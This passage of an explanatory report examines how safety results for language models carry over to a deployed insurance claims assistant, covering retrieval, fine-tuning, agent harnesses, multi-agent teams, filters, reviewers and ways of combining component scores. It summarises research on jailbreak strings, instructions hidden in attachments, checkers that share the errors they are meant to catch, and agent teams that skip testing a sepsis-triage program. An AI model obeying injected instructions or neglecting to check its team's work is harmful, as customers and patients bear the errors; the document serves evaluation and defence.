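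Retrieval can improve security in one respect. An and colleagues used an algorithm to find strings of text that made a model answer questions it normally refuses. Most strings that worked on Llama-3-8B alone failed once documents were attached. Strings tailored to the documents worked better, but adding one to a question also changed which documents the search returned, which made the attack less effective. These results offer a builder little reassurance, because a determined attacker would develop strings against the assistant itself.

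### Instructions and fine-tuning

Instructions are the easiest way to change a model's behaviour, and the assistant's would certainly include something like "answer only from the policy documents". The Bloomberg experiment used a similar instruction, and letting models use their own knowledge as well made almost no difference to safety. To test how far models followed the instruction, An and colleagues paired harmless questions with random documents. A model that followed it fully would have answered almost nothing correctly, but Phi-3-Medium answered 28.8 percent of the questions correctly from memory, compared with 1.9 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models presumably break the instruction more often than these figures show, since an accuracy score does not count wrong answers from memory. The insurer's model may therefore fill a gap in the retrieved clauses with what home policies usually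 say.

Instructions can also interfere with each other. When Gringras tested another agent framework for possible inclusion in the study, a benchmark's restrictive instructions suppressed the framework's own functions in all ten cases with GPT-5.2. An insurer that adds "reply in one short sentence" to fix the assistant's tone could stop it from asking when the pipe burst.

Fine-tuning changes the model, so strictly speaking the developer tested a different one. The difference can be large. Zephyr, a fine-tuned version of the open model Mistral with the safety training removed, gave unsafe answers to 38.5 percent of the Bloomberg questions when given no documents, compared with 8.7 and 20.5 percent for two Mistral models. This is not a clean before-and-after comparison, because Mistral exists in several versions. Few insurers would also remove safety training on purpose. Fine-tuning on thousands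 of old claims letters could improve the assistant's grasp of policy language, but the builder would need to run the safety tests again.

### Tools and agent software

A harness is the software through which a model acts. It gives the model its tools, decides what stays in the model's context, passes back error messages and determines when a run stops. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks, and added two harnesses from model developers, for 66 combinations in total. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks, three of the models solved these percentages of 63 tasks:

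| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 41.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60.3 | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1 | 17.5 | 11.1 | 28.6 |

Claude beats GPT by five tasks in OpenHands but loses by 19 tasks, or 30 points, in PI. Each task was scored on only one run, so Claude's lead in OpenHands could be luck, though its deficit in PI is much harder to explain by chance. Spending more did not reliably improve results. GPT-6 Astra did better in PI at $4.66 per task than in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94.

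Many of the causes were mundane. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so 34 runs waited indefinitely on a command that never finished, and the model received no error to react to. OpenHands ends a run when a model repeats a failing action. This stopped 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi kept sending an edit request without the text to insert. In one case, Kimi had completed its design but sent the same malformed request four times and was cut off before it had written any code. The same design passed in two other harnesses. The models could usually repair an error if the harness returned it in a usable form.

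The assistant's tools are simpler, but the same thing can happen to it. If the policy database hangs without returning an error message, the model may answer from general knowledge when it would otherwise have apologised and asked the customer to wait.

Other comparisons find much smaller effects. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compares three models in three harness settings on 36 research and development tasks. The models ranked the same in every setting, and the best result from three attempts differed by at most 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found differences of zero to eight percentage points for the same model, most of them statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, the number of tokens (the units of text that models process and providers bill for) per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. In *PolyWorkBench*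 (2026), a test of long office-style tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8's score ranged from 0.698 to 0.923 across four harnesses, while GLM-5.1's varied by no more than 0.009.

Taking the best of three attempts hides unreliability that matters to customers, who get the first attempt. When *Beyond Final Scores* averages the attempts, Kimi's score changes by as much as 0.055. The results also suggest that sensitivity to the workflow depends on the model and task, so a builder can't apply a standard correction to a published score.

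*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) covers retail customer service, the closest match to the insurer's tasks. Changing only the scaffold (this surrounding software) changed GPT-4o's score by 0.267, or four tasks out of 15. Random variation between runs was about half that size, so the experiment shows that an effect is plausible but does not measure it precisely.

### Dividing the work among several agents

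Developers increasingly split a job among several copies of a model. Gringras compared asking a model questions directly with using three workflows, across six models and four safety benchmarks, and scored 60,112 answers. In one workflow, the model could use simple tools in a loop. In another, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's draft. In the third, called map-reduce, the model broke the question into parts, answered each part separately and merged the results.

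Direct questions produced safe answers 75.9 percent of the time. The rate was 75.1 percent with the tool loop and 75.0 percent with the critic, which both count as equivalent to direct questioning under the two-point margin Gringras had fixed in advance. With map-reduce, it was 68.6 percent. The main suspected cause is lost information. Three of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and the model copies working on the parts rarely saw the answer options, so they were in effect answering a different question.

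Splitting a question can lose information in real use as well as in testing, so this may not be just a measurement error. For example, if one copy of the model receives only "does the policy cover burst pipes?" and another receives only "what does a new kitchen floor cost?", neither has the information that the house was empty for six weeks.

The averages also combine increases for some models with decreases for others. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras used Opus 4.6 to build much of the test software, which could have affected Opus's results, but map-reduce still lowered the average by 5.6 points with Opus left out.

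In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when agents have different jobs. A single agent, or a team of one manager and eight programmers running on the same model, had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals with the given data, so each had to trade lives against money.

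Teams of agents made worse choices than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and one and five points with two less capable models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the gaps for the other models were 12 to 17 points. A builder therefore couldn't predict the gap from the model's general ability or from its result on another task.

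Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it when they did notice. The single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across the models, but it fell to four once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours. On the news task, the same explanation worked consistently for only one model.

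Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the sepsis score by 26 points on average over the ordinary team. A written safety specification alone raised it by 15, and the two together raised it by 32. The specification did not make agents test more, so it probably worked by making each of them more cautious. A group chat also helped, but less reliably.

This finding may not hold elsewhere, because all five models were Claude models and a higher safety score on these tasks necessarily meant a worse business score. It still fits the burst pipe example closely. If an assistant uses separate agents to look up the policy, run the search and write the draft, each can finish its job without any of them checking whether the customer got the right answer.

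### Filters and reviewers

A filter can only help with the harms it covers. Indira Saravanan and Fraser scored answers with three safety classifiers of the kind that builders also use as filters. On questions about fraud and scams, LlamaGuard flagged 14.8 percent of the answers, WildGuard 16.2 percent and ShieldGemma 0.2 percent. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual material, but not fraud. An insurer that installed it could wrongly conclude from the few alerts that nobody was getting help with false claims. A stricter setting usually lowers reliability, because the filter blocks more legitimate questions.

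Automatic reviewers have a mixed record. The critic in Gringras's experiment raised the share of truthful answers on a test of common misconceptions from 83.5 to 87.6 percent, but GPT-5.2's overall safety score fell by 3.9 points. In the sepsis experiment, Srinivasan and colleagues tried three ways of arranging reviews among the agents, each with ordinary and with safety-focused instructions, and none reliably closed the gap. Reviewing each module separately reveals little about a fault that appears only when the modules run together.

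A second check adds less when it makes the same mistakes as the first. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) works this out for an assistant that answers questions about financial regulation. A typical answer takes twelve steps. If each step is wrong 3 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.97¹², or about 31 percent. Redundant checking should reduce this to about 3.2 percent if errors are independent. Guo reports measuring 4.7 percent and attributes the difference to correlated errors.

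Guo calls the measured value "deployment-measured" but also states that the assistant ran only on a university's collection of compliance texts and never served regulated users. The value should be treated with some caution because real customers would probably ask harder questions and cause more correlated errors.

The reviewers in all these experiments were software. A person can notice details that a model misses, such as a customer's passing mention of her long holiday, but a human reviewer who sees only the clauses the search returned will miss the same amendment as the checker. Giving the reviewer direct access to the policy would make the two checks far more independent.

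### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, claim that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question by looking at a model alone. Their main example is a phishing email, which may contain only a polite request to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which is not part of the model's input, so a model could avoid writing such emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for instance in email scanners.

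An honest customer and a fraudster may both ask the model, in the same words, for help describing water damage to a kitchen floor. The model can't tell them apart, but the insurer also has photographs, a claims history and a loss adjuster. No test score for refusing to assist fraud could replace these checks.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit the claim more than their title suggests. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they expect the argument to apply less strongly to bias, accidents and hostile inputs. They accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful in any context and that a model should refuse to produce it. They also say that studying models makes sense when the concern is that people will rely on flawed legal or medical advice. A wrong answer about insurance cover raises a similar concern.

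Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its use, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. In safety engineering, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) draw a related distinction in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. They use "upstream" for concerns that don't depend on a particular application, such as whether a model can explain how to make a bomb, and "downstream" for safety in a specific context of use.

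The best argument for upstream testing is that the model's developer has access that others lack. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left commercial models out of their experiment because the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service, and they invited researchers with internal access to run the benchmark instead. The assistant's builder likewise can't freely ask a commercial model hundreds of questions about nerve agents, and it also lacks the expertise to judge the answers. It makes more sense for the developer to run such tests once, thoroughly, than for every firm that builds a chatbot to repeat them badly.

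Who should run a test depends on who has the necessary access, but the result may still change downstream. The Bloomberg experiment involved the kind of general harm that upstream tests cover, yet adding a few Wikipedia paragraphs changed the outcome. A developer could partly address this by also testing its model with typical documents and tools attached, and publishing those results alongside those for the model alone.

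### How much the assistant can inherit

On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, the insurer could use the model's test results for the few kinds of content that are harmful everywhere, but would have to gather nearly all other evidence about misuse in context. Cullen's view lets the insurer use more of the model's results, but requires a judgement for each risk. The experiments give some guidance for that judgement, suggesting that a model's unsafe results are more likely to hold for the assistant than its safe ones. A substantial share of the questions that drew unsafe answers from models alone also did so when the models were given documents, and so did many new questions. A known weakness in the model is therefore a reason to suspect the assistant until a test shows that the workflow contains it, while a clean result for the model gives much less reassurance.

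Applied to the insurer's assistant, this gives roughly the following.

| Evidence about the model | What the assistant can inherit | What would undo it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's account of the training data | Nearly all of it | Fine-tuning, or an endpoint that serves an altered model |
| Refusal of content that is harmful in any context | A good part, with a spot check | Fine-tuning, or documents that contain such content |
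| A known weakness, such as misreading exclusions | A presumption that the assistant shares it | Tests showing that the checker or reviewer catches the errors |
| High accuracy with every relevant clause supplied | A reason to choose this model | A search that misses clauses |
| Ignorance of something dangerous | Very little | A document or tool that supplies it |

Models' safety rankings carry over only partly when a workflow adds documents. In the Bloomberg experiment, models that were safer alone mostly remained safer with documents. But in the later test, Qwen was the third safest of five models alone and the least safe when given documents on the topic. A builder can reasonably use published rankings to shortlist models, then compare them inside its own workflow.

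If a property seems likely to carry over, the builder can check this by running some of the developer's test questions through the complete assistant and comparing the scores. Gringras's method of fixing an acceptable difference beforehand works well here if the builder applies it to each property separately. The tool loop and the critic both passed on the pooled score, but only four of the twelve comparisons on individual benchmarks passed across all three workflows.

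The check also needs many questions. Gringras calculates that 500 questions per setup give an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of about 5.8 points from a score of 90 percent. With the same number of questions, a three-point fall from that score would be missed about two times in three. Putting the same questions to the model and the assistant makes a fall somewhat easier to detect. But if the insurer will accept no more than one false promise of cover in 200 answers, a change far too small for this check to detect could push the assistant over that limit.

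## Rules for combining results from the parts

In an invented example, the assistant's builder tests the parts separately and sends the insurer three results. The search finds every applicable clause for 95 percent of questions. The model answers correctly 97 percent of the time when it has those clauses. The checker stops 80 percent of wrong answers. The insurer needs a combination rule, which is a formula or procedure that turns results for several parts or properties into one verdict. The usual rules give very different verdicts on these numbers, and the insurer cannot learn from most of them how often a customer will get a wrong answer.

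### Following the questions through the assistant

The insurer can work out that figure by following the questions through the workflow in order, using at each step the success rate that applies after what has already happened. Such a rate is a conditional probability. The calculation needs two numbers that the builder left out. One is how often the model answers correctly without the right clauses, perhaps because the question was easy. Say this is 20 percent. The other is how often the checker stops a right answer, say 2 percent. With a vertical bar for "given that", the share of right drafts is:

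P(right) = P(found) × P(right | found) + P(missed) × P(right | missed)

= 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.9315

So 93.15 percent of drafts are right and 6.85 percent are wrong. The checker lets through a fifth of the wrong drafts (1.37 percent of all drafts) and 98 percent of the right ones (91.29 percent). About 1.5 percent of the answers that go straight to customers are therefore wrong (1.37 / (1.37 + 91.29)). The remaining 7.3 percent of drafts go to the human reviewer, and about a quarter of those are right.

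If the checker stops only 40 percent of wrong drafts, about 4.3 percent of delivered answers are wrong, nearly three times as many. This could easily happen even if nobody misreported a test. Of the 6.85 percent of drafts that are wrong, 4.00 percentage points come from searches that missed a clause and 2.85 from the model misreading clauses it had. The checker sees only the clauses the search returned, so it lacks the same clauses the model lacked. Suppose the builder tested the checker on planted misreadings and it stops 80 percent of those. If it stops only one in nine of the errors caused by missing clauses, it stops about 40 percent of wrong drafts overall.

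The table applies the other common rules to the same two assistants.

| Rule | Checker stops 80% of wrong drafts | Checker stops 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the three scores | 90.7 | 77.3 |
| Lowest of the three scores | 80 | 40 |
| Every score must reach 75 | Pass | Fail |
| Product of the three scores | 73.7 | 36.9 |
| Right answers among those delivered | 98.5% | 95.7% |

The averages imply error rates of about 9 and 23 percent, but the real rates are 1.5 and 4.3 percent. The averages do fall when the assistant gets worse, but how far they fall depends on how the builder chose to score the checker. If the builder reports the share of all drafts that the checker sorts correctly, the checker's two scores are 96.8 and 94.0. The average then falls only from 96.3 to 95.3, while the errors reaching customers nearly triple.

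### What an average hides

A weighted average multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results, with weights that sum to one:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

An average describes how good the scores are overall, assuming that a strength in one place makes up for a weakness in another. That assumption is reasonable for several tests of the same thing. *TrustLLM* averages its datasets within a characteristic, and *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) accepts this because there is usually no reason to favour one dataset. The assumption is much less reasonable when combining scores for security and memory.

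*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) combines ten scores for an AI agent into a trust score from 0 to 100. Security has a weight of 0.08, so with the weights alone, an agent with zero for security and perfect marks for everything else would get 92. To prevent this, Nag and colleagues cap the total at 30 if the score for security, for faithfulness to what the tools returned, or for keeping to the expected course of action is 29.9 or lower.

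The cap catches the obvious case, but it makes the total drop sharply at the threshold. An agent with nine perfect scores and 30 for security gets 94.4 overall, while one with 29.9 for security gets 30. The cap can also miss a severe weakness to one kind of attack, because the security score is itself a weighted average over six kinds. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model abandon its safety rules, count for 20 percent of that score. An agent that gave in to every jailbreak but resisted all other attacks would score 80 for security, far above the threshold, and would lose 1.6 points of its total if the other nine scores stayed the same. Nag and colleagues describe their weights as defaults that still need calibrating, but calibration would not remove this effect.

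Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves that a weighted average can rank one system above another that is better on the most important dimension. Under the weights in *AgentAudit*, for example, and ignoring the cap, a gain of 4.4 points on each of the other nine scores offsets a 50-point fall in security.

Some assessors instead use a weighted geometric mean, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) combines a model's safety score with a measure of its capability in this way. A zero anywhere makes the total zero, but the total can still be high when one score is very low. Nine scores of 100 and a 10 for security, again with a weight of 0.08, give 83. The same dashboard offers a "worst-case" setting, which takes the lowest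 score on each test item and averages these minimums. An insurer that sees a worst-case score in a sales document should therefore ask at which level the minimum was taken.

### The weakest part

The minimum rule gives the whole the score of its weakest part:

S = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

Taking the minimum suits a situation in which an opponent can choose where to attack. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses this rule to grade the independence of audits of AI agents. Each audit gets three grades from 0 to 3, based on: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. An audit by a regulator's appointee can score 3 for control, but it scores 0 on the other two if the auditor runs the audited system's own model and relies on that system's account of itself. The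 average is 1, but the minimum, 0, describes the audit better because a bad system needs only one of these weaknesses to get a favourable report.

Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge limits to their rule. The three scales are only rankings, so a 1 on one scale need not be as bad as a 1 on another, and splitting a grade in two on a single scale can change the verdict of an unchanged audit. For an audit with grades of 1, 2 and 3, the lowest grade is for control. Yet in their numerical model, the shared technology is the weaker point, because such an auditor finds a fault with a probability of only 0.509 and reports a fault it has found with a probability of 0.6. They chose the inputs to that model rather than measuring them.

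*Modelling Trust and Trusted Systems* (Oliver and Kuure, 2026) raises a different objection. The paper is about remote attestation, in which a device proves to a server what hardware and software it is running, usually with measurements signed by a security chip. It describes this process using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the mappings between them. For a device made of several parts, the paper first states the minimum rule and then explains why real devices do not follow it.

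Oliver and Kuure give the example of a medical ventilator. Its main board has a security chip, while the gas sensors inside can supply only a serial number, without cryptographic proof. Under the minimum rule, the whole ventilator would be only as trustworthy as its sensors. But the main board sits between the sensors and the outside world and can protect them, so the ventilator may deserve more trust than its sensors. Oliver and Kuure leave a formal rule for such cases to future work. One standard construction they considered gives the minimum again.

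Suppose, similarly, that the model in the insurer's assistant obeys instructions hidden in an attachment in 30 percent of attempts. If the lookup tool uses the customer's own login and can open only her policy, an attacker who takes over the model still can't reach anyone else's policy through the tool. The model's score then has little bearing on that privacy risk, and taking the minimum would exaggerate it. This protection holds only if every route to other customers' data passes through the boundary and the boundary doesn't rely on the part it guards against. The login restriction can meet both conditions, but the checker fails the second because it relies on the search whose errors it would have to catch.

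Taking the minimum can also overstate how reliable a service is. When every step in a chain has to succeed, the chain can't succeed more often than its weakest step, so the lowest success rate is an upper limit. The lower of the search and model success rates is 95 percent, but both steps succeed on only 92.15 percent of questions.

### Pass marks

An all-must-pass rule sets a threshold for each score and accepts the service only if it reaches them all:

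Pass if s₁ ≥ t₁ and s₂ ≥ t₂ and … and sₙ ≥ tₙ

Under this rule, the insurer learns whether the service meets each requirement. Excellent privacy can't make up for poor security, and every score can keep its own unit. An assessor can repeat the same checks later to see whether the service still passes.

Lonkar recommends such gates for software that reads invoices and bank statements, where a dropped minus sign does more damage than a misspelled word. The assessor fixes the limits before seeing any results, and compares each limit with an upper bound on the error rate, not with the rate observed in the test. Using the upper bound matters most when a test finds no errors. If 200 test questions produce no false promise of cover, the usual 95 percent upper bound on the true rate is still about 1.5 percent, three times the insurer's limit of one in 200. To pass, the assistant would have to answer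 598 questions without a false promise.

A gate doesn't record how far a result is from the limit, so a service that narrowly misses one limit gets the same verdict as one that misses them all. Adding gates also increases the chance of failing by bad luck. If each of ten independent tests has a 5 percent chance of failing a service that deserves to pass, such a service will fail at least one of them about 40 percent of the time.

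Where the assessor puts the gates matters even more for an LLM-based service. With a pass mark of 95 percent for each part, the search and the model both pass, although only 93.15 percent of the drafts are right. The assessor therefore has to apply at least one gate to the answers customers receive.

### Multiplying success rates

If a task succeeds only when every step does, and the steps fail independently, the chance of success is the product of the success rates:

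P(all succeed) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

*GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026) applies the rule of multiplying independent success rates to data from real use. The GraphFlow system runs workflows that people have drawn as diagrams. In 2025, three clinics tried an early version for 8,728 patients, with one run per patient, and 97.08 percent of the runs completed. Outside systems caused most of the errors that ended runs, for instance when a doctor lacked permission to place orders in a certain department. If each external call succeeded 97.08 percent of the time, five independent calls would all succeed about 86 percent of the time, and ten about 74 percent.

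The second pair of figures is an illustration, not a measurement. Each run counted only one external call, the one that creates an order in the patient record system, and the prototype did not fully record what happened afterwards. Morris and colleagues also point out that failures are often correlated, for example when several calls depend on a server that is down, and that retries or staff can recover a failed call. So the true rate could be better or worse. The prototype also lacked the component that is supposed to prove workflows correct, so the pilot did not test it.

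Correlated failures can make a calculation from the pooled success rate misleading. The success rate was 98.96 percent at the first clinic, 100 percent at the second (on only 102 runs) and 88.90 percent at the third. Repeating the ten-call calculation for each clinic gives about 90, 100 and 31 percent. The average of these, weighted by the number of runs, is 79 percent, compared with 74 percent from the pooled rate. The pooled calculation underestimated success across the three clinics because failures that cluster in one place spoil fewer runs in total. It greatly overestimated success at the third clinic, where more than two runs in three would fail.

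### Failures that happen together

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) shows that when two parts tend to fail on the same cases, multiplying their success rates underestimates how often a chain that needs both will succeed, while multiplying their failure rates overestimates how well one part backs up the other.

The main experiment used two agents in sequence on 6,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Program code graded the results, which avoided errors from an LLM judge. Both agents ran on the same small model from Mistral. The first failed 39.4 percent of the tasks and the second 37.2 percent. Both failed on 36.3 percent of tasks, compared with the 14.6 percent expected if their failures were independent. When at least one agent failed, both failed 90.0 percent of the time. Both agents succeeded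 on 59.7 percent of tasks, well above the 38.1 percent predicted by multiplying their success rates.

The second agent worked from the first one's output, so some of these failures may have carried over from the first agent. But failures were also strongly correlated in two other setups, where the agents never saw each other's work. Switching the second agent to a model from another company reduced the overlap from 90 to 79 percent. Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted that switching to another company's model would help more than switching to a different model from the same company, but they found no consistent evidence for this.

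Other results suggest that the problem is not specific to one small model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Better models may therefore be worse at catching each other's mistakes than their accuracy suggests. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) finds that a checker helps less the more its own solutions resemble those of the model it checks, and that a checker from another model family often does better. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), even specialised decision models made many of the same mistakes as language models, so passing doubtful cases from one to the other helped little.

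Engineers met this problem long before language models. Ghanem and Al-Bander recall an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than independence would predict. They borrow a formula from reliability engineering for the chance that a fault escapes k reviewers who share some technology:

P(escape) = γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

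Here γ is the chance that a shared cause makes every reviewer miss the fault, and q is the chance that a single reviewer misses it otherwise. Adding reviewers shrinks the second term but does not change γ. When the assistant faithfully summarizes an incomplete set of clauses, the fault counts largely toward γ, because even ten checkers that read the same clauses would pass most of these summaries.

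An assessor who wants to assume nothing about dependence can still set limits. For a chain, the success rate lies somewhere between these two values:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

The search and the model together therefore succeed between 92 and 95 percent of the time, which is an informative range. For four parts at 75 percent each, the range is 0 to 75 percent, which is nearly useless. Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow such ranges by measuring how often pairs and triples of parts succeed together. On 717 four-stage tasks, the pair measurements alone guaranteed a success rate of at least about 25 percent, and adding the triples raised that minimum to 41 percent. The complete chain actually succeeded on 53 percent of those tasks. If the builder can run the whole chain, counting its successes is simpler and gives a better answer.

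### The composition theorem in *Raven*

Sometimes the builder has to estimate the result before the whole assistant exists, or after changing one part of it. The company EverMind AI gives a rule for this in *Raven* (2026), which describes a system that divides large jobs among several AI agents. Let εⱼ be the chance that step j fails given that all the earlier steps succeeded. Then:

P(workflow fails) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

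Every failed run has a first step that went wrong. The share of runs that first go wrong at step j is at most εⱼ, so the total share of failed runs is at most the sum of the εⱼ. This holds even if the steps are not independent. For the assistant's drafts, the search fails 5 percent of the time and the model fails 3 percent of the time after a successful search, so at most 8 percent of drafts are wrong. The actual figure was 6.85 percent, mainly because the model sometimes answers correctly without the right clauses.

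The theorem holds only if each step's success gives the next step what it needs, and success at every step means the final result is correct. A search tested only for finding one relevant clause, like the one in the assurance case, does not meet this condition. Passing results from one part to the next also counts as a step and has its own chance of failure.

The more demanding condition is that the tests must establish each εⱼ for the part as it runs in the workflow, on the inputs that reach it after the earlier steps have succeeded. An average from a separate benchmark is not enough. *Raven* gives an extreme example in which two steps depend on the same coin toss, the first succeeding on heads and the second on tails. Tested separately, each succeeds half the time. Multiplying these rates gives a 25 percent success rate for the workflow, but it never succeeds, because the second step fails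 whenever the first succeeds.

The same thing can happen to the assistant in a milder form. Suppose the builder measured the model's 97 percent accuracy by giving it exactly the right clauses, and accuracy falls to 90 percent when the search also returns similar clauses from other policies. This drop is much smaller than the one Indira Saravanan and Fraser saw with distracting passages, but the share of right drafts still falls from 93.15 to 86.5 percent, and wrong drafts nearly double. Both of the builder's test results would still be true, but the formula would need 90 percent instead of 97.

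The remedy takes fairly little work. The builder saves what the search returns for a sample of real customer questions, tests the model on those results, and then tests the checker on the drafts the model wrote from them. These tests measure the conditional rates directly and show whether the checker stops 80 or 40 percent of the errors that will reach it in use. After changing the search, the builder has to collect new results and retest the model, even if the model hasn't changed.

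The theorem gives an upper limit on how often the workflow fails rather than predicting it. If each of ten steps fails up to 10 percent of the time, the limits add up to 100 percent, which guarantees nothing, although the workflow may do reasonably well.

### Properties with no common scale

The calculations so far measure only whether the answers are correct. An insurer also cares about privacy, and there is no natural way to combine the two into one score. Suppose one version of the assistant answers 98.5 percent of questions correctly but reveals another customer's details in one conversation in 10,000, while a second version answers 97 percent correctly and reveals no other customer's details. Averaging the scores would require weights that set how many wrong answers are as bad as one disclosure. Counting only conversations that are both correct and private avoids choosing weights, but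 it treats a leaked medical claim as no worse than a wrong premium date.

Some results can't be ranked against each other. Oliver and Kuure compare a device that has proved its identity but supplied no measurement of its software with one whose measurement is valid but unsigned. They put neither above the other because each offers something the other lacks. The minimum rule would give a system made of the two the highest level below both, which in their scheme is complete failure. That seems much too harsh, given what each part offers.

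*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) argues that when AI is used in high-stakes work, a high score on one dimension of trustworthiness doesn't make up for failure on another, because each dimension protects something different. A composite score can still be a useful summary, but it may suggest that a service is trustworthy when certain groups of users have no good reason to rely on it.

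A single score helps a buyer who has to choose, such as an insurer ranking five competing assistants on seven properties. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* proposes building the score from the user's own preferences instead of a default average. The need to choose is a good reason for the buyer to calculate a score, but a weak reason for the builder to supply only that score, because another insurer may weigh privacy quite differently. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) treats weights and combination rules as dependent on context, and proposes that providers declare and justify them in a standard format so that oversight bodies can compare them.

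A builder can meet both needs by reporting a profile, with a separate result for each property, and leaving any total to the reader. Nag and colleagues publish their ten scores beside the total, so a reader can at least undo the weighting. With invented numbers, part of a profile for the assistant might look like this:

| Property | Result for the whole assistant | Insurer's limit | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
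| Reliability | 4 false promises of cover in 1,000 answers; true rate could be 0.9% | 0.5% | Not shown |
| Privacy | No disclosures in 3,000 conversations; true rate could be 0.1% | 0.1% | Met |
| Security | No successful attacks in 500 attempts; true rate could be 0.6% | 1% | Met |
| Fairness | 98.8% right for first-language customers, 95.8% for others | Gap of 2 points | Not met |

If one customer in ten writes in a second language, the overall share of right answers is still 98.5 percent, so reporting only that figure would hide the fairness problem. Of the two rows without a pass, the builder can settle the reliability row by testing several thousand more questions, but it has to change the assistant to meet the fairness limit.

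## A certification scheme that follows the service from training to output

Tests on the search, the model and the checker show how those parts behave when they run. Other evidence concerns what happened earlier, such as which texts the developer trained the model on and how it was later adapted. In *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications*, Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2026) propose combining both kinds of evidence into one verdict. A certification authority lists the behaviours it would accept from the service and the checks for each. A laboratory runs the checks, and the authority signs a certificate if the results establish at least one acceptable behaviour from start to finish. The scheme is a research proposal, unlike the commercial certificates providers can already obtain.

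### Earlier certificates for software services

The scheme grew out of the Milan group's work on ordinary software. A traditional certification model specifies the property, the target, and a procedure for collecting evidence. The certification authority writes the model and an accredited laboratory carries it out. The approach suits software that does the same thing every time.

In *Test-Based Security Certification of Composite Services*, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2018) proposed a "virtual" certificate for services that a firm assembles from other firms' services. It infers the security of the whole service from the certificates of its parts, without testing the whole. They acknowledge that it deserves less trust than a certificate based on fresh tests, but accept this because firms replace cloud services too often to retest the whole service each time. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues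 also argue, in *A semi-automatic and trustworthy scheme for continuous cloud service certification*, that static checks become ineffective when services change while running.

The idea of dimensions comes from *Multi-Dimensional Certification of Modern Distributed Systems*, by Anisetti, Ardagna and Bena, which compares five services that do the same job. Two look equally reliable if an assessor examines only the running software, since each has three copies in three data centres. But one is a single large program that had no code review, while the other consists of small, reviewed components. The assessor therefore also examines how the software was developed and how it was evaluated. A service must pass in all three dimensions, which applies the all-must-pass rule to kinds of evidence.

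*Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) adapts this to machine learning, with data, training process and model as the three factors. Its example is a malware detector that has to withstand attackers who disguise malicious software. The training data passed because a search found no samples planted by an attacker. The training process failed because the developers had used neither of two required hardening techniques. The model also failed because it caught none of the disguised samples, when it was required to catch more than 95 percent.

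The last result alone would have justified refusing a certificate. The training evidence is still useful because it suggests a cause that the developers can investigate first. The three results could lead to separate certificates or to a single one under "predefined rules", but the article does not give those rules. It also leaves open how to combine certificates when one machine-learning component feeds another.

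### Five gaps, three types and four dimensions

Bena and colleagues identify five gaps in the usual ways of assessing LLM-based applications. The table summarises them, with the scheme's response to each.

| Gap | Problem | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | Developers often keep training secret, and the data are too large to inspect even when public | Record every check and its dependencies, so readers can see what the laboratory examined |
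| Choice of property | Most tests measure accuracy or performance | Certify properties such as security, fairness and robustness |
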